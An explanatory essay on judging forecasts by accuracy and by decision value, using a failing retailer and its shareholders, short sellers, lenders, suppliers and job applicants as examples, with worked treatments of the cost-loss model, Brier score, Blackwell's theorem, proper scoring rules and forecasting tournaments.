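# When a forecast is useful: accuracy, timing and the decision it informs, with short and long positions as the example

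## One forecast about a failing company, and the different people who could use it

A forecast is a statement about what will happen, or about how likely it is. People usually judge it by comparing it with what happens. But a forecast helps someone only through an action they take, and people who receive the same forecast may have quite different actions open to them, so even an accurate forecast can be very valuable to one person and have no value to another.

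Suppose that in January an analyst correctly concludes that a listed retailer, whose shares trade at $20, is in serious financial trouble. A shareholder, a short seller, a buyer of put options, a lender, a supplier and a job applicant could all use this forecast. Depending on what they are deciding, they may need to know whether the company really is in trouble, when the trouble will become a crisis, how far the shares or the business will fall, and whether the share price already reflects the bad news.

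### Six users

The shareholder has a *long position*, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) guide *Stock Purchases and Sales* explains as owning shares and expecting them to rise. She must decide whether to keep her shares or sell them. If she thinks the trouble makes each share worth about $12, she should sell at $20, and she doesn't need to know when other investors will agree with her. She does need to know how much of the bad news is already in the price. If the shares had already dropped to $12 for the same reasons, the analyst's conclusion would be *priced in*, meaning that the market price already reflects it and acting on it earns nothing extra. Howard Marks (2001) made this point about economists' forecasts in *You Can't Predict. You Can Prepare*, a memo to clients of the investment firm Oaktree. He argued that markets already incorporate the economists' consensus,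 so an investor who shares it cannot expect above-average returns even when it is right.

A short seller bets that a share price will fall. To open a *short position*, he borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back later for less. If he sells 1,000 shares at $20 and buys them back at $5, he makes $15,000 before costs. If the price rises to $35 instead, he loses $15,000, and his potential loss is unlimited because the price can keep rising. Owners who lend out their shares usually charge a *borrow fee*, a yearly percentage of the shares' market value. At 10%, a $20,000 position costs $2,000 a year if the price doesn't change. The short seller must also pay the lender any dividend on the borrowed shares, according to older SEC guidance.

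His broker also requires collateral. Interactive Brokers, a brokerage firm, explains that under a US rule called Regulation T, a short seller must begin with a deposit of 150% of the position's value. Here that is $30,000, and the sale of the borrowed shares supplies $20,000 of it. If the price then rises, the broker can demand more collateral, which is known as a *margin call*, and can close the position if the short seller doesn't provide it. The short seller needs an answer to all four questions, including the date, because waiting costs him money and he may not be able to wait as long as he would like.

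A *put option* is a contract that gives its buyer the right to sell at a fixed price until a fixed date. Suppose she pays $3 for the right to sell one share of the retailer at $20 until the end of June. If the share drops to $5 in May, her right is worth about $15 and she is $12 ahead. If it stays above $20 until July and then drops to $5, she loses her $3. She can't lose more than that, and no broker can force her out early, but she has a hard deadline. The fall must also be large enough to cover what she paid, so at the end of June the share must be below $17 for her to profit. Sellers of puts charge more when they expect a collapse, so she can overpay if the bad news is already widely known.

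The lender is a bank whose loan to the retailer falls due in two years. It must decide whether to extend the loan, ask for security or get out of it, and the share price matters little to that decision. The bank wants to know whether the retailer will fail before the repayment date and, if so, how much it would recover. If the retailer repays in full and collapses a year later, the bank loses nothing.

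For a supplier who ships clothes to the retailer and waits sixty days for payment, the problem is similar but the period is much shorter. He can ship on credit, insist on cash or stop shipping, and he can reconsider with every order. His decision also becomes evidence for other people. *AS 2415*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, includes default on a loan and suppliers' denial of the usual trade credit among its examples of signs of financial difficulty that an auditor may come across. A supplier who hears the analyst's warning and demands cash therefore adds a sign of trouble and leaves the retailer with less cash.

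The job applicant must decide whether to apply, and perhaps whether to move to another city for the job. She fears losing the job, which can happen well before a bankruptcy or without one. *Job Applications to Distressed Firms* (2012), a summary published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that a company's employment falls on average by 27% in the two years surrounding a bond default, and by 50% or more around a bankruptcy filing. An exact date would add little for her, because if the retailer is likely to shed a quarter of its staff in the next few years, she already has enough reason to look elsewhere, unless the salary makes up for the risk.

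Real applicants seem to act on this sort of undated judgement. *Boarding a Sinking Ship?* (Brown and Matsa, 2016) used data from a large online job-search platform. In its survey, job seekers' impressions of companies' financial health agreed well with the prices of credit default swaps, which are contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. During the financial crisis, major financial firms' job postings drew fewer and weaker applicants as the firms' distress rose. The pattern held across postings for the same job, and advertised salaries, if anything, went up, so worse offers do not explain it. Applications dropped most among the people with the most to lose from a bad choice, those with weak state unemployment insurance and those who would have had to move from another state. These large firms were constantly in the news, though, and applicants to a mid-sized retailer may know much less.

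### Predictions and assessments

The analyst in the example has made an *assessment*, which is a judgement of a thing's present condition or worth that doesn't say when any consequences will follow. A *prediction* gives the probability that an event will happen by a given date, as in "there is a 30% chance that the retailer will file for bankruptcy by 31 December". *Forecast* covers both. Everyday English separates these words less sharply, but people who work with troubled companies make much the same distinction.

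Under AS 2415, an auditor must evaluate whether there is "substantial doubt" that a company can continue as a going concern, which roughly means staying in business and paying its debts as they fall due. The evaluation covers no more than one year beyond the date of the financial statements. If the auditor finds signs of trouble serious enough to raise such doubt, he examines management's plans to sell assets, borrow, cut spending or raise capital, and judges how likely they are to work. If substantial doubt remains, he adds a paragraph saying so to the audit report, and he may not make it conditional by writing that doubt may arise if losses continue. The auditor is "not responsible for predicting future conditions or events", and if a company collapses within the year after a report that raised no doubt, the collapse does not by itself show that the auditor did poor work. The assessment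 has an outer time limit but gives no probability or expected date of failure.

Marks wrote that knowing where one stands in an economic cycle is "very different from predicting the timing, extent and shape" of the next move. He thought such predictions were impossible, but that knowing one's position in the cycle was enough to act on. Oaktree trimmed its holdings of cyclical companies when growth was strong and bought when the economy was depressed. He conceded that Oaktree might well sell too early, which he thought far better than selling too late. This policy suits the shareholder in the example much better than the short seller.

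An assessment still implies something about the future. An analyst who calls a retailer seriously troubled implies that it is more likely than most to default, shrink or fail, and otherwise none of the six people would care. The assessment lacks only a date, and without one it is hard to say when the analyst would have been wrong. A number alone does not supply the date, so "The shares are worth $12" is precise but still an assessment.

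Some users already know what period the forecast must cover. The bank can use the analyst's assessment to estimate the probability of a default before its loan falls due, and the supplier can do the same for the next sixty days. The short seller's contract sets no such date, so he has to estimate when other investors will change their minds about the company.

### Calibration and the Brier score

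Once a forecaster gives dates and probabilities, other people can check her *calibration*, the agreement between her stated probabilities and how often the events happen. She is well calibrated if, among all the companies to which she gives a 30% chance of bankruptcy within a year, about 30% go bankrupt. Meteorologists call this reliability. Measuring it takes many forecasts. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather scientists linked to the World Meteorological Organization, points out that a single probability forecast is difficult to verify. For example, the retailer's surviving the year would not make a 30% forecast of bankruptcy right or wrong.

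The *Brier score* puts a number on the errors. For each forecast, take the gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the gap, and average over all *N* forecasts:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Suppose Anna gives each of ten companies a 30% chance of going bankrupt within a year, and three do. Her squared error is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 for each failure and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 for each survivor, so her score is (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.21. Ben gives five of the companies a 60% chance and the other five 0%, and all three failures are among the first five. His score is (3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 + 5 × 0) / 10 = 0.12.

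Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. Ben scores better because he separated the weak companies from the sound ones, an ability that meteorologists call resolution. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score equals a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for resolution, plus a term for how uncertain the events were to begin with. The calibration penalty is zero for both forecasters. The uncertainty term is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which is Anna's whole score. Ben's credit for resolution is 0.09, because the failure rate in each of his groups is 0.3 away from the overall rate and 0.3² = 0.09. A bank with loans to all ten companies could use Ben's forecasts to decide which borrowers to treat differently, whereas Anna's would give it no reason to distinguish between them.

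A low Brier score can also mislead. The Joint Working Group cautions that the rarer an event is, the easier it is to get a good score with no real skill. If one company in a hundred fails each year, a forecaster who gives every company a 0% chance of failure scores 0.01 but gives no warning of the failure.

### What makes a forecast good

In *What is a good forecast?*, Allan Murphy (1993) distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. *Consistency* is the match between the forecast and what the forecaster believes. *Quality* is the match between forecasts and events, which calibration and the Brier score measure in part. *Value* is the benefit, in money or otherwise, that decision-makers get from using the forecasts.

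Suppose an analyst privately puts the retailer's chance of bankruptcy at 60%. If he writes "some risk" because the retailer is a client of his bank, his forecast is inconsistent with his judgment. It is also inconsistent if he ignores his uncertainty and writes that the retailer will go bankrupt. In *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, Barbara Brown quotes Murphy, who called ignoring uncertainty "an extreme form of inconsistency" and thought it generally does the greatest possible damage to a forecast's quality and value.

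A forecast's quality can easily differ from its value to the person using it. The Joint Working Group gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is accurate but of little use to anyone. The same is true of a forecast that a large, profitable water company will survive the month. The group also describes a weather model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but in the wrong spots. The forecast is poor by most standard measures, but it may be very useful to someone writing the public forecast for the region. An analyst can similarly get the timing of an event wrong. If she gives a 90% chance of bankruptcy by the end of March and it comes in September, she gets a bad Brier score, but the forecast's value can still differ for each user. The job applicant who heeded it is glad of it, while the holder of a put that expired in June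 is not.

Improving a forecast's quality does not guarantee that it will be more valuable. Murphy reported that the relationship between quality and value is nonlinear, and that value may not rise steadily with quality unless one considers the several aspects of quality, such as calibration and resolution, together.

People who accept all three of Murphy's definitions can still disagree about what makes a forecast useful, and they have defended four main views. One is that a forecast is worth what it adds to somebody's decision, so it is worth nothing if everyone would have acted the same way without it. Others put accuracy first, because they think forecasters should get the probabilities right and let each user decide what to do with them. A third group, mostly concerned with rare and extreme events, holds that the size of the gain or loss matters more than the chance of being right. The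 last view puts timing first. The venture capitalist Fred Wilson wrote in *Timing*, a post on his blog AVC, that a short seller has to know how, why and when a thing will blow up.

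## The view that a forecast is worth what it adds to a decision

Murphy wrote in his 1993 essay that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and acquire value only by influencing their users' decisions. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, begin with this remark when they explain how the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services, measures its own performance. They draw the strong conclusion that the sole purpose of a weather forecast is to help someone decide.

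Forecasts take time and money to produce, so whoever pays for them needs to know whether a better one is worth the price. The buyer can't judge this from an accuracy score, because it isn't measured in anything the buyer cares about. To decide whether to hire an analyst who would lower its Brier score from 0.15 to 0.13, a bank needs to know how many loans it would handle differently on her advice and how much it would save on them.

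### The value of information

The *decision value* of a forecast is how much better a decision-maker does, on average, by acting with it than without it. Decision theorists call this idea the *value of information* and define it as the most a decision-maker would pay for a piece of information before choosing what to do. For someone who cares only about average gains and losses in money, the two amounts are equal.

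Suppose the clothing supplier sends $10,000 invoices to many shops, and 2% of the invoices go unpaid. He can insure an invoice in full for $300. Without a forecast he should insure none of them, because the average loss on an uninsured invoice is $200, less than the premium. A credit analyst then offers him calibrated forecasts that give nine-tenths of the shops a 1% chance of failing to pay and the other tenth an 11% chance. He now insures only the invoices to the riskier shops. His average cost per invoice falls to $120 (0.9 × $100 in losses plus 0.1 × $300 in premiums). The forecasts save him $80 per invoice, so he should pay up to $80 for each one.

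The same forecasts would be worthless to him if the premium were much higher or lower. At $1,200 he would not insure even the risky shops, whose invoices lose him $1,100 on average. At $50 he would insure every shop, since even the safe ones lose him $100. The analyst is equally accurate in both cases, but nothing she reports would change what he does. Before paying for a forecast, a buyer can list the possible answers and ask what he would do after each one. If he would do the same thing every time, the forecast has no value for his decision.

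A decision-maker who knows how reliable a forecast is can't lose by receiving it for free, because he can always ignore it, but he can lose if he trusts a bad one. If the analyst wrongly gave ordinary shops an 11% chance of failing to pay, the supplier would spend $300 to avoid an average loss of $200. With a perfect forecast, the supplier would insure only the 2% of invoices that were going to go unpaid. This would reduce his average cost per invoice from $200 to $6, so no forecast about payment can be worth more than $194 per invoice to him.

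These amounts are averages over everything that might happen. When a risky shop pays on time, the supplier has wasted $300, but this doesn't show that the forecast was worthless or that he was wrong to buy insurance.

### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists usually study a forecast's value to a decision with the *cost-loss model*. A user can pay *C* for a precaution against a bad event. If he doesn't and the event happens, he loses *L*.

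| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Precaution | *C* | *C* |
| No precaution | *L* | 0 |

Let *p* be the probability of the event. With the precaution, the user pays *C* whatever happens. Without it, he loses *L* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, which averages *pL*. He should therefore take the precaution when *pL* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when

*p* > *C*/*L*

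The right-hand side is his *cost-loss ratio*. The supplier's is $300/$10,000, or 3%, so he should insure at 11% and not at 1%.

Real ratios are often low. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* cites estimates of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. An orchardist with a ratio of 0.05 should protect his crop against a danger with a 6% chance of occurring, even though nearly all such precautions will be unnecessary. A forecaster who gives only yes-or-no answers would be unlikely to say "yes" at 6%, and if he did, he would mislead users whose precautions are expensive. A probability lets each user apply their own threshold.

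The rule uses the stated probability as given, so it works only if the forecaster is calibrated. If she isn't, users can often correct her forecasts from her record. For example, if the event happened after 20% of her 10% forecasts, they can treat "10%" as 20%.

In the basic model, the precaution gives complete protection and the user cares only about average expense. Richardson shows that neither assumption is essential. If the supplier's insurance pays only 80% of an unpaid invoice, he divides its cost by the $8,000 it can save him, and his threshold rises from 3% to 3.75%. If a single unpaid invoice could ruin him, he may sensibly insure even when the chance of non-payment is only 2%, paying more on average to avoid that risk.

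The losses don't have to be measured in money. Richardson suggests asking the user to imagine choosing between the certain result of taking the precaution and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The threshold for acting is the probability of the worst outcome at which the user has no preference between the two options.

Many decisions are about how much to do. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2018) extends the model to a user who pays *C* for each unit of protection and loses *L* for each unit by which the protection falls short. That user should buy protection up to the level that the outcome has a *C*/*L* chance of exceeding. If *C*/*L* is 0.1, for example, she should prepare for the amount of rain that has a 10% chance of being exceeded.

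### Relative economic value

The supplier's saving of $80 depends on the size of his invoices, which makes it hard to compare with other users' savings. *Relative economic value* expresses the saving as a share of what a perfect forecast would save:

*V* = (*E*(no forecast) − *E*(forecast)) / (*E*(no forecast) − *E*(perfect forecast))

Here *E* is average expense. A user without a forecast is assumed to know how often the event happens in the long run, and to take the precaution either always or never, whichever is cheaper. The score is 0 if a forecast saves nothing, 1 if it is perfect, and negative if following it costs more than doing without it. The supplier's forecasts score 80/194, or 0.41.

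Two kinds of mistake reduce the value. A missed event costs the user *L* when he could have paid *C*, and a false alarm costs him *C* when he could have paid nothing. Let *H* be the share of events for which he took the precaution and *F* the share of non-events for which he took it. Write π for the long-run frequency of the event and α for the cost-loss ratio. When α is at least as large as π, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues give the formula

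*V* = *H* − *F* × ((1 − π)/π) × (α/(1 − α))

The supplier insures 55% of the invoices that go unpaid and about 9% of those that shops pay, which is his false-alarm rate. The formula multiplies that rate by about 1.5, subtracts the result from the 55%, and again gives 0.41.

Relative value is highest for a user whose cost-loss ratio equals the long-run frequency of the event. Without a forecast, this user would do equally well by always taking the precaution or never taking it, so he has the most use for information that distinguishes the occasions when the event will happen from those when it won't. The multiplier in the formula is then 1, and *V* equals *H* − *F*, which meteorologists call the Kuipers score or the Peirce skill score.

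### From weather forecasting to economics

Richardson traces the cost-loss model to a 1922 paper on weather warnings by the Swedish meteorologist Anders Ångström. In the United States, Jack Thompson of the Weather Bureau published on the subject in 1952, and again in 1955 with Glenn Brier, who had introduced the Brier score in 1950. Glahn (2004), who joined the Bureau in 1958 and worked down the hall from both men, calls their papers from this period landmarks.

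Murphy (1977) used the cost-loss model to compare the value of three kinds of information: the long-run frequency of an event, yes-or-no forecasts and probability forecasts. Calibrated probabilities can never be worth less than yes-or-no forecasts made from them, because users can convert a probability into a yes or no at the threshold that suits them.

Richardson applied the model to ECMWF's forecasts in 2000. The Centre runs its weather model many times, as an *ensemble*, and uses the share of runs in which an event happens as the event's probability. Richardson's later results cover five-day forecasts of more than 1 mm of rain or snow in a day, for the winter of 2001–02. Yes-or-no forecasts from a single run gave users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 about 40% of the value of perfect forecasts. Users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 gained nothing from them. The ensemble's probabilities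 were worth more to every user and helped a much wider range of them.

His results for heavier falls, of more than 20 mm in a day, are good evidence for judging forecasts by their decision value. These falls happened about 2% of the time. The ensemble's Brier skill score, which is 0 for a forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency and 1 for a perfect one, was only 0.06. Yet the users who benefited most, those with low cost-loss ratios, got about 60% of the value of perfect forecasts. Someone who looked only at the skill score might have stopped producing a forecast that these users needed.

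Whether a larger ensemble is worth its computing costs depends on who will use it. In an idealised study, Richardson compared ensembles of different sizes for a common event and a rare one that were equally predictable by the Brier skill score. Increasing the number of runs from 10 to 50 helped users in general for both events. Further increases did little for users concerned with the common event, but they continued to help users with low cost-loss ratios who were concerned with the rare one.

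The economists Clive Granger and Hashem Pesaran brought this approach into their field. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Forecast Evaluation* (1996), they proposed judging forecasts by their average realised value to the decision-maker. In *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* (2000), they observed that meteorologists had continued to use decision theory to evaluate forecasts, while the standard textbooks on economic forecasting hardly mentioned it.

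They also connected the Kuipers score with the tests finance researchers use to check whether an investor can time the market. If the event is a rise in share prices, the score is the fraction of rises that the investor predicted minus the fraction of falls that he mistook for rises. An investor who always predicts a rise scores 0, because both fractions are 1.

Even real skill at timing may not improve an investor's decision once trading costs are included, and Granger and Pesaran examined when stock-market predictability can still be exploited after these costs. Suppose a forecaster correctly tells an investor who holds cash that shares will probably earn 0.3% more than cash next month. If buying the shares and selling them again costs 0.5%, he should stay in cash for the month, as he would have done without the forecast. An investor with lower trading costs could profit from the same information.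 Granger and Machina later made the general point in *Forecasting and Decision Theory* that a decision-maker's preferences, opportunities and constraints all affect how forecasts compare.

### Two forecasters and four users

Two users can disagree about which of two forecasters is better, and both can be right. Suppose a town has four equally common weather patterns, with different chances of rain the next day. Forecasters A and B can each recognise only some of the patterns.

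| True chance of rain | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. A can't tell the two drier patterns apart and says 10% for both. The true chance is 2% on half of those days and 18% on the other half, which averages 10%. B can't tell the two wetter patterns apart and says 70% for both, which is also the average of their true chances.

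A has the better Brier score. For a calibrated forecaster, the average squared error on days with a forecast of *p* is *p*(1 − *p*). A therefore scores (0.09 + 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.09)/4 = 0.130, and B scores (0.0196 + 0.1476 + 0.21 + 0.21)/4 = 0.147.

A builder will lose $100 if rain falls on his fresh concrete, but he can cover it for $12, so covering it is worthwhile only when the chance of rain is above 12%. It rains on 40% of days, so without a forecast he always covers it and pays $12. When A says 10%, he leaves it uncovered. She says this under both of the drier patterns, where his average losses are $2 and $18, and he pays $12 under each of the other two, so his average expense is (2 + 18 + 12 + 12)/4 = $11. With B's forecasts, he leaves the concrete uncovered at 2% but covers it at 18%. This reduces his average expense to (2 + 12 + 12 + 12)/4 = $9.50, so he should prefer B even though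 B has the worse Brier score.

A market trader also stands to lose $100 if it rains, but moving her stall indoors costs $60. Without a forecast she never moves it, and she loses $40 a day on average. With A's forecasts she moves only when A says 90%, and her average cost is (2 + 18 + 50 + 60)/4 = $32.50. With B's she moves whenever he says 70%, including the days when the true chance is only 50% and she would do better to stay outside. Her average cost is then (2 + 18 + 60 + 60)/4 = $35, so she should prefer A.

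The table adds two more users who could each lose $100. A precaution would cost one of them $1 and the other $95.

| Cost of precaution | No forecast | With A | With B | With a perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | $1 | $1 | $0.40 |
| $12 | $12 | $11 | $9.50 | $4.80 |
| $60 | $40 | $32.50 | $35 | $24 |
| $95 | $40 | $40 | $40 | $38 |

Neither forecaster gives a probability below 1% or above 95%, so the user with the $1 precaution always takes it and the user with the $95 precaution never does. A's relative value is 0.14 to the builder and 0.47 to the trader, while B's is 0.35 and 0.31. B is the better forecaster for anyone whose precaution costs between $2 and $18, and A is better for anyone whose precaution costs between $50 and $90. All other users do equally well with either.

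### When one forecaster is better for everyone

Sometimes every user can agree on which of two forecasts is more useful. The statistician David Blackwell worked out when this happens for any source of information about an unknown fact, which he called an experiment. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, used a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which one experiment is more informative than another if a decision-maker who uses it can achieve any result that the other makes possible, whatever losses are at stake.

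Blackwell's theorem makes it unnecessary to check every possible decision. As QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains, one source is at least as good as another for every user if and only if adding random noise to the first can reproduce the second. Statisticians call the noisier version a *garbling*. For example, a forecaster who sees the true chance of rain but rolls a die to decide when to misreport it produces a garbling of what she saw.

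A user who has the original forecasts can't be worse off than a user of the garbled ones, because she can roll the die herself and then do whatever the other user would have done. The harder half of the proof shows that if garbling one source's forecasts can't produce the other's, the other source is better for some decision.

DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, used the condition to rank calibrated forecasters. The lowest-ranked forecaster gives the long-run frequency every time, as Anna did when she gave all ten companies a 30% chance of bankruptcy. The highest-ranked says only 0% or 100% and is always right. Many pairs of forecasters in between cannot be ranked against each other.

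A and B are such a pair. When someone garbles calibrated forecasts and keeps the result calibrated, each new forecast is an average of some of the old ones. A's forecasts run from 10% to 90% and B's from 2% to 70%, so averaging A's can't produce B's 2%, and averaging B's can't produce A's 90%. Neither set of forecasts is therefore a garbling of the other, and by the theorem each is better for somebody.

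For an event that either happens or doesn't, a numerical test also uses a curve showing the share of a forecaster's forecasts at or below each probability. The area under this curve from zero up to a user's cost-loss ratio, multiplied by *L*, is the amount the user saves compared with always taking the precaution. For the builder, whose ratio is 0.12, the area is 0.01 with A and 0.025 with B, which gives the savings of $1 and $2.50 in the example. One forecaster is at least as good as another for everyone if her area is at least as large at every ratio. B's area is larger at ratios between 0.02 and 0.18, and A's is larger between 0.50 and 0.90, so neither is at least as good as the other for everyone. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) proved that all the methods of comparison it considered agree when there are two possible states of the world.

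If the builder and the trader get both forecasts and know both forecasters' records, they can identify the pattern every day, because each of the four patterns produces a different pair of forecasts. The builder then pays $9.50 and the trader $32.50, the same as each would pay using only the better forecaster for them. Averaging the two forecasts works less well because it gives 6%, 14%, 60% and 80%, none of which is the true chance. DeGroot and Fienberg also warn that an average of calibrated forecasts may not be calibrated.

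Some recent researchers accept that often no predictor is best overall. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), which deals partly with teaching people to classify medical cases, argues against forcing all learning systems into a single ranking, because their relative value can change with the probability at which a doctor would intervene. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) proposes an "informativeness gap", which measures how far one calibrated predictor falls short of another. The gap is zero exactly when the first predictor meets Blackwell's condition, meaning that it is at least as useful as the second to every decision-maker.

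### When nobody knows the costs

Calculating decision value requires knowing what the user stands to gain or lose, and forecasters usually don't know this. Richardson acknowledges that little is known about real users' costs and losses. Some users also keep this information private. A short seller, for example, has good reason not to tell an analyst how large his position is or how much more he can afford to lose, since other traders could use this against him.

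People can also disagree about what the losses are. Palmer and Richardson describe a regional governor deciding whether to evacuate a city before a possible hurricane. The loss includes human suffering, and they accept that their measure works only if someone can, in principle, put a number on it. Residents who would have to leave and officials who would be held responsible for any deaths may choose very different numbers. An evaluator who uses one group's number takes that group's side, even if the result looks like a neutral measure of the forecast.

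Weather services therefore calculate relative value for every cost-loss ratio from 0 to 1 and plot it as a curve, so users can look up their own ratio without disclosing it. ECMWF regularly updates such plots on its website. *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, a page from the US weather agency NOAA, also compares forecasts by cost-loss ratio. It identifies users who could not benefit from the agency's single-run forecast even after it was converted into probabilities. Developers of newer weather models have adopted the method too. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) uses it to assess a model's forecasts of extreme weather.

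These curves can show which users a new system would help. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compares an ensemble with Aardvark, an AI system that gives a single yes-or-no forecast. In one comparison of day-ahead forecasts, Aardvark had value only for users with ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, while the ensemble had value from 0.01 to 0.89. For unusually strong winds, the ensemble's highest value was 0.34, against Aardvark's 0.23. But the ensemble had value only up to a ratio of 0.25, while Aardvark had value up to 0.28, so the few users with ratios between those limits could benefit only from Aardvark, even though it looked worse overall.

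A plot often makes it unnecessary to settle a dispute about losses. Suppose one official puts the cost-loss ratio of a precaution at 0.05 and another at 0.15. If A and B were the available forecasters, both officials should choose B. They would have to resolve their disagreement only if one of them thought the ratio was above 0.50. Decision value can therefore be useful before everyone agrees about the payoffs, though the plot doesn't help when the plausible range of ratios is very wide.

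The method still has limits. The curves for probability forecasts usually show what users would gain if they all acted at the best threshold, so users who act at a different one will gain less than the curves show. Estimating a curve also takes many past cases. A weather service gets new ones every day, whereas an analyst of failing retailers may see only a few bankruptcies a year.

The model fits some decisions better than others. It assumes that the user's precaution doesn't affect the event, but a supplier who demands cash may push a weak retailer closer to failure. Richardson's results also assume that the consequences don't change with time. That is reasonable for a bank whose loan has a fixed repayment date, but a short seller pays a borrow fee for as long as he waits, so he can't describe his position with a single *C* and a single *L*. He can calculate what a forecast is worth to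 him with a model that includes time.

A forecaster who publishes for everyone may be able to issue only A's forecasts or B's. The curves show that builders will do better with one and traders with the other, so she has to decide how much weight to give each group. She could weight users by their number or by how much they stand to lose, if she knew either. The Brier skill score also weights users, since it equals the overall value to users spread evenly across all cost-loss ratios.

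## The view that accuracy should come first

A forecaster who publishes for everyone can try to get the probabilities right and let each user apply his own threshold, so she doesn't have to decide how much weight to give each user. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, accept that the true value of a forecast is its usefulness to whoever uses it, but they still want a measure of quality that doesn't depend on any particular user.

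A forecaster usually doesn't know who will use her forecast. If she publishes a 30% chance that a retailer will go bankrupt within a year, suppliers, lenders, landlords and employees may all read it, and some will face decisions she doesn't know about.

Anyone can also check her accuracy, because a Brier score requires only the stated probabilities and the outcomes. An outsider trying to work out what the clothing supplier saved would need his invoices, his insurance premium and his word for what he would have done without the forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, compared 85 forecasts of rain with what happened. When the forecasters had given a chance of 80% or more, it rained only half the time. A reader who knows nothing about meteorology can see that the forecasters were too confident of rain.

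A score tied to one user's results can also distort the forecasts. Suppose the supplier, who insures an invoice when the chance of non-payment is above 3%, pays his analyst a share of what he saves. She could report every chance above 3% as 100% and every chance below it as 0% without changing his savings. But a bank that relied on her forecasts would refuse to lend to a shop with a 4% chance of failing. The distortion is worse when an analyst shares in the user's gains but not his losses. A short seller's analyst paid this way gains by exaggerating every company's chance of collapse.

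Brier complained that weather forecasters were often tempted into "hedging" or "playing the system", because it could be easier to predict how a forecast would affect their score than to predict the weather. He wanted a scoring method that would not influence forecasters in any undesirable way.

### What makes a scoring rule proper

A *proper scoring rule* is an accuracy score on which forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. It is *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the term to a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy, and the idea to at least 1952.

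The Brier score is strictly proper. Suppose an analyst believes that the chance of a bankruptcy is *q* but reports *p*. She expects a penalty of (1 − *p*)² with probability *q* and a penalty of *p*² with probability 1 − *q*. Her expected score is therefore

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

Her report doesn't affect the last term. The term before it is zero if she reports her actual belief, *q*, and positive if she reports anything else, so honesty gives her the lowest expected penalty. If she believes the chance is 30%, her expected penalty is 0.21 if she reports 30%, 0.25 if she reports 50%, and 0.30 if she reports 0%.

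Squaring the gap is essential. If the penalty were simply the distance between the forecast and the outcome, the same analyst would expect a penalty of 0.3 + 0.4*p*, and she would do best to report 0%. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) gives another example. An urn contains a red, a green and a blue ball, and someone draws one at random. A person who gives each colour a probability of one third is off by two thirds on the colour drawn and by one third on each of the others, for a total of 4/3. A person who gives every colour a probability of zero is off by a total of only 1, even though one of the three colours is certain to be drawn.

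Bröcker and Smith argue that people who evaluate computer models need proper scores too, even though the models have no motive to cheat. Under an improper score, a forecast with exactly the right probabilities can score worse, on average, than one with the wrong probabilities. An evaluator who used such a score to choose between two models could easily pick the worse one.

Even a small change can make a proper score improper. Gneiting and Raftery point out that this generally happens when an evaluator converts a score into a skill score, which measures improvement over a reference forecast such as the long-run frequency. The problem is minor for the Brier skill score because the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows, as Murphy showed in 1973.

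### Forecasting tournaments

The psychologist Philip Tetlock applied this kind of scoring to world politics. In the 1980s, he noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going and what would happen next (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He began asking experts for probabilities on questions with definite answers, and published about two decades of results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which teams of researchers competed to produce the most accurate probabilities. Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Don Moore led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which called its most accurate volunteers "superforecasters".

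A tournament uses only questions that have a deadline and an answer outsiders can verify, so it can score predictions but not assessments. It should also compare forecasters on the same questions. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores from different sets of forecasts may reflect how predictable the events were as well as how good the forecasters were.

Public tournaments are still running, including one that the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) is holding from 28 August 2026 to 1 January 2027, with new questions every week and $5,000 in prizes. Metaculus also runs contests between professional forecasters and AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how a team of the best AI systems scored against the professionals, with 0 meaning a tie. The AI team lost clearly in the second quarter of 2025, scoring −20.03. It scored −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer,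 when the difference between the teams was far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every individual AI system.

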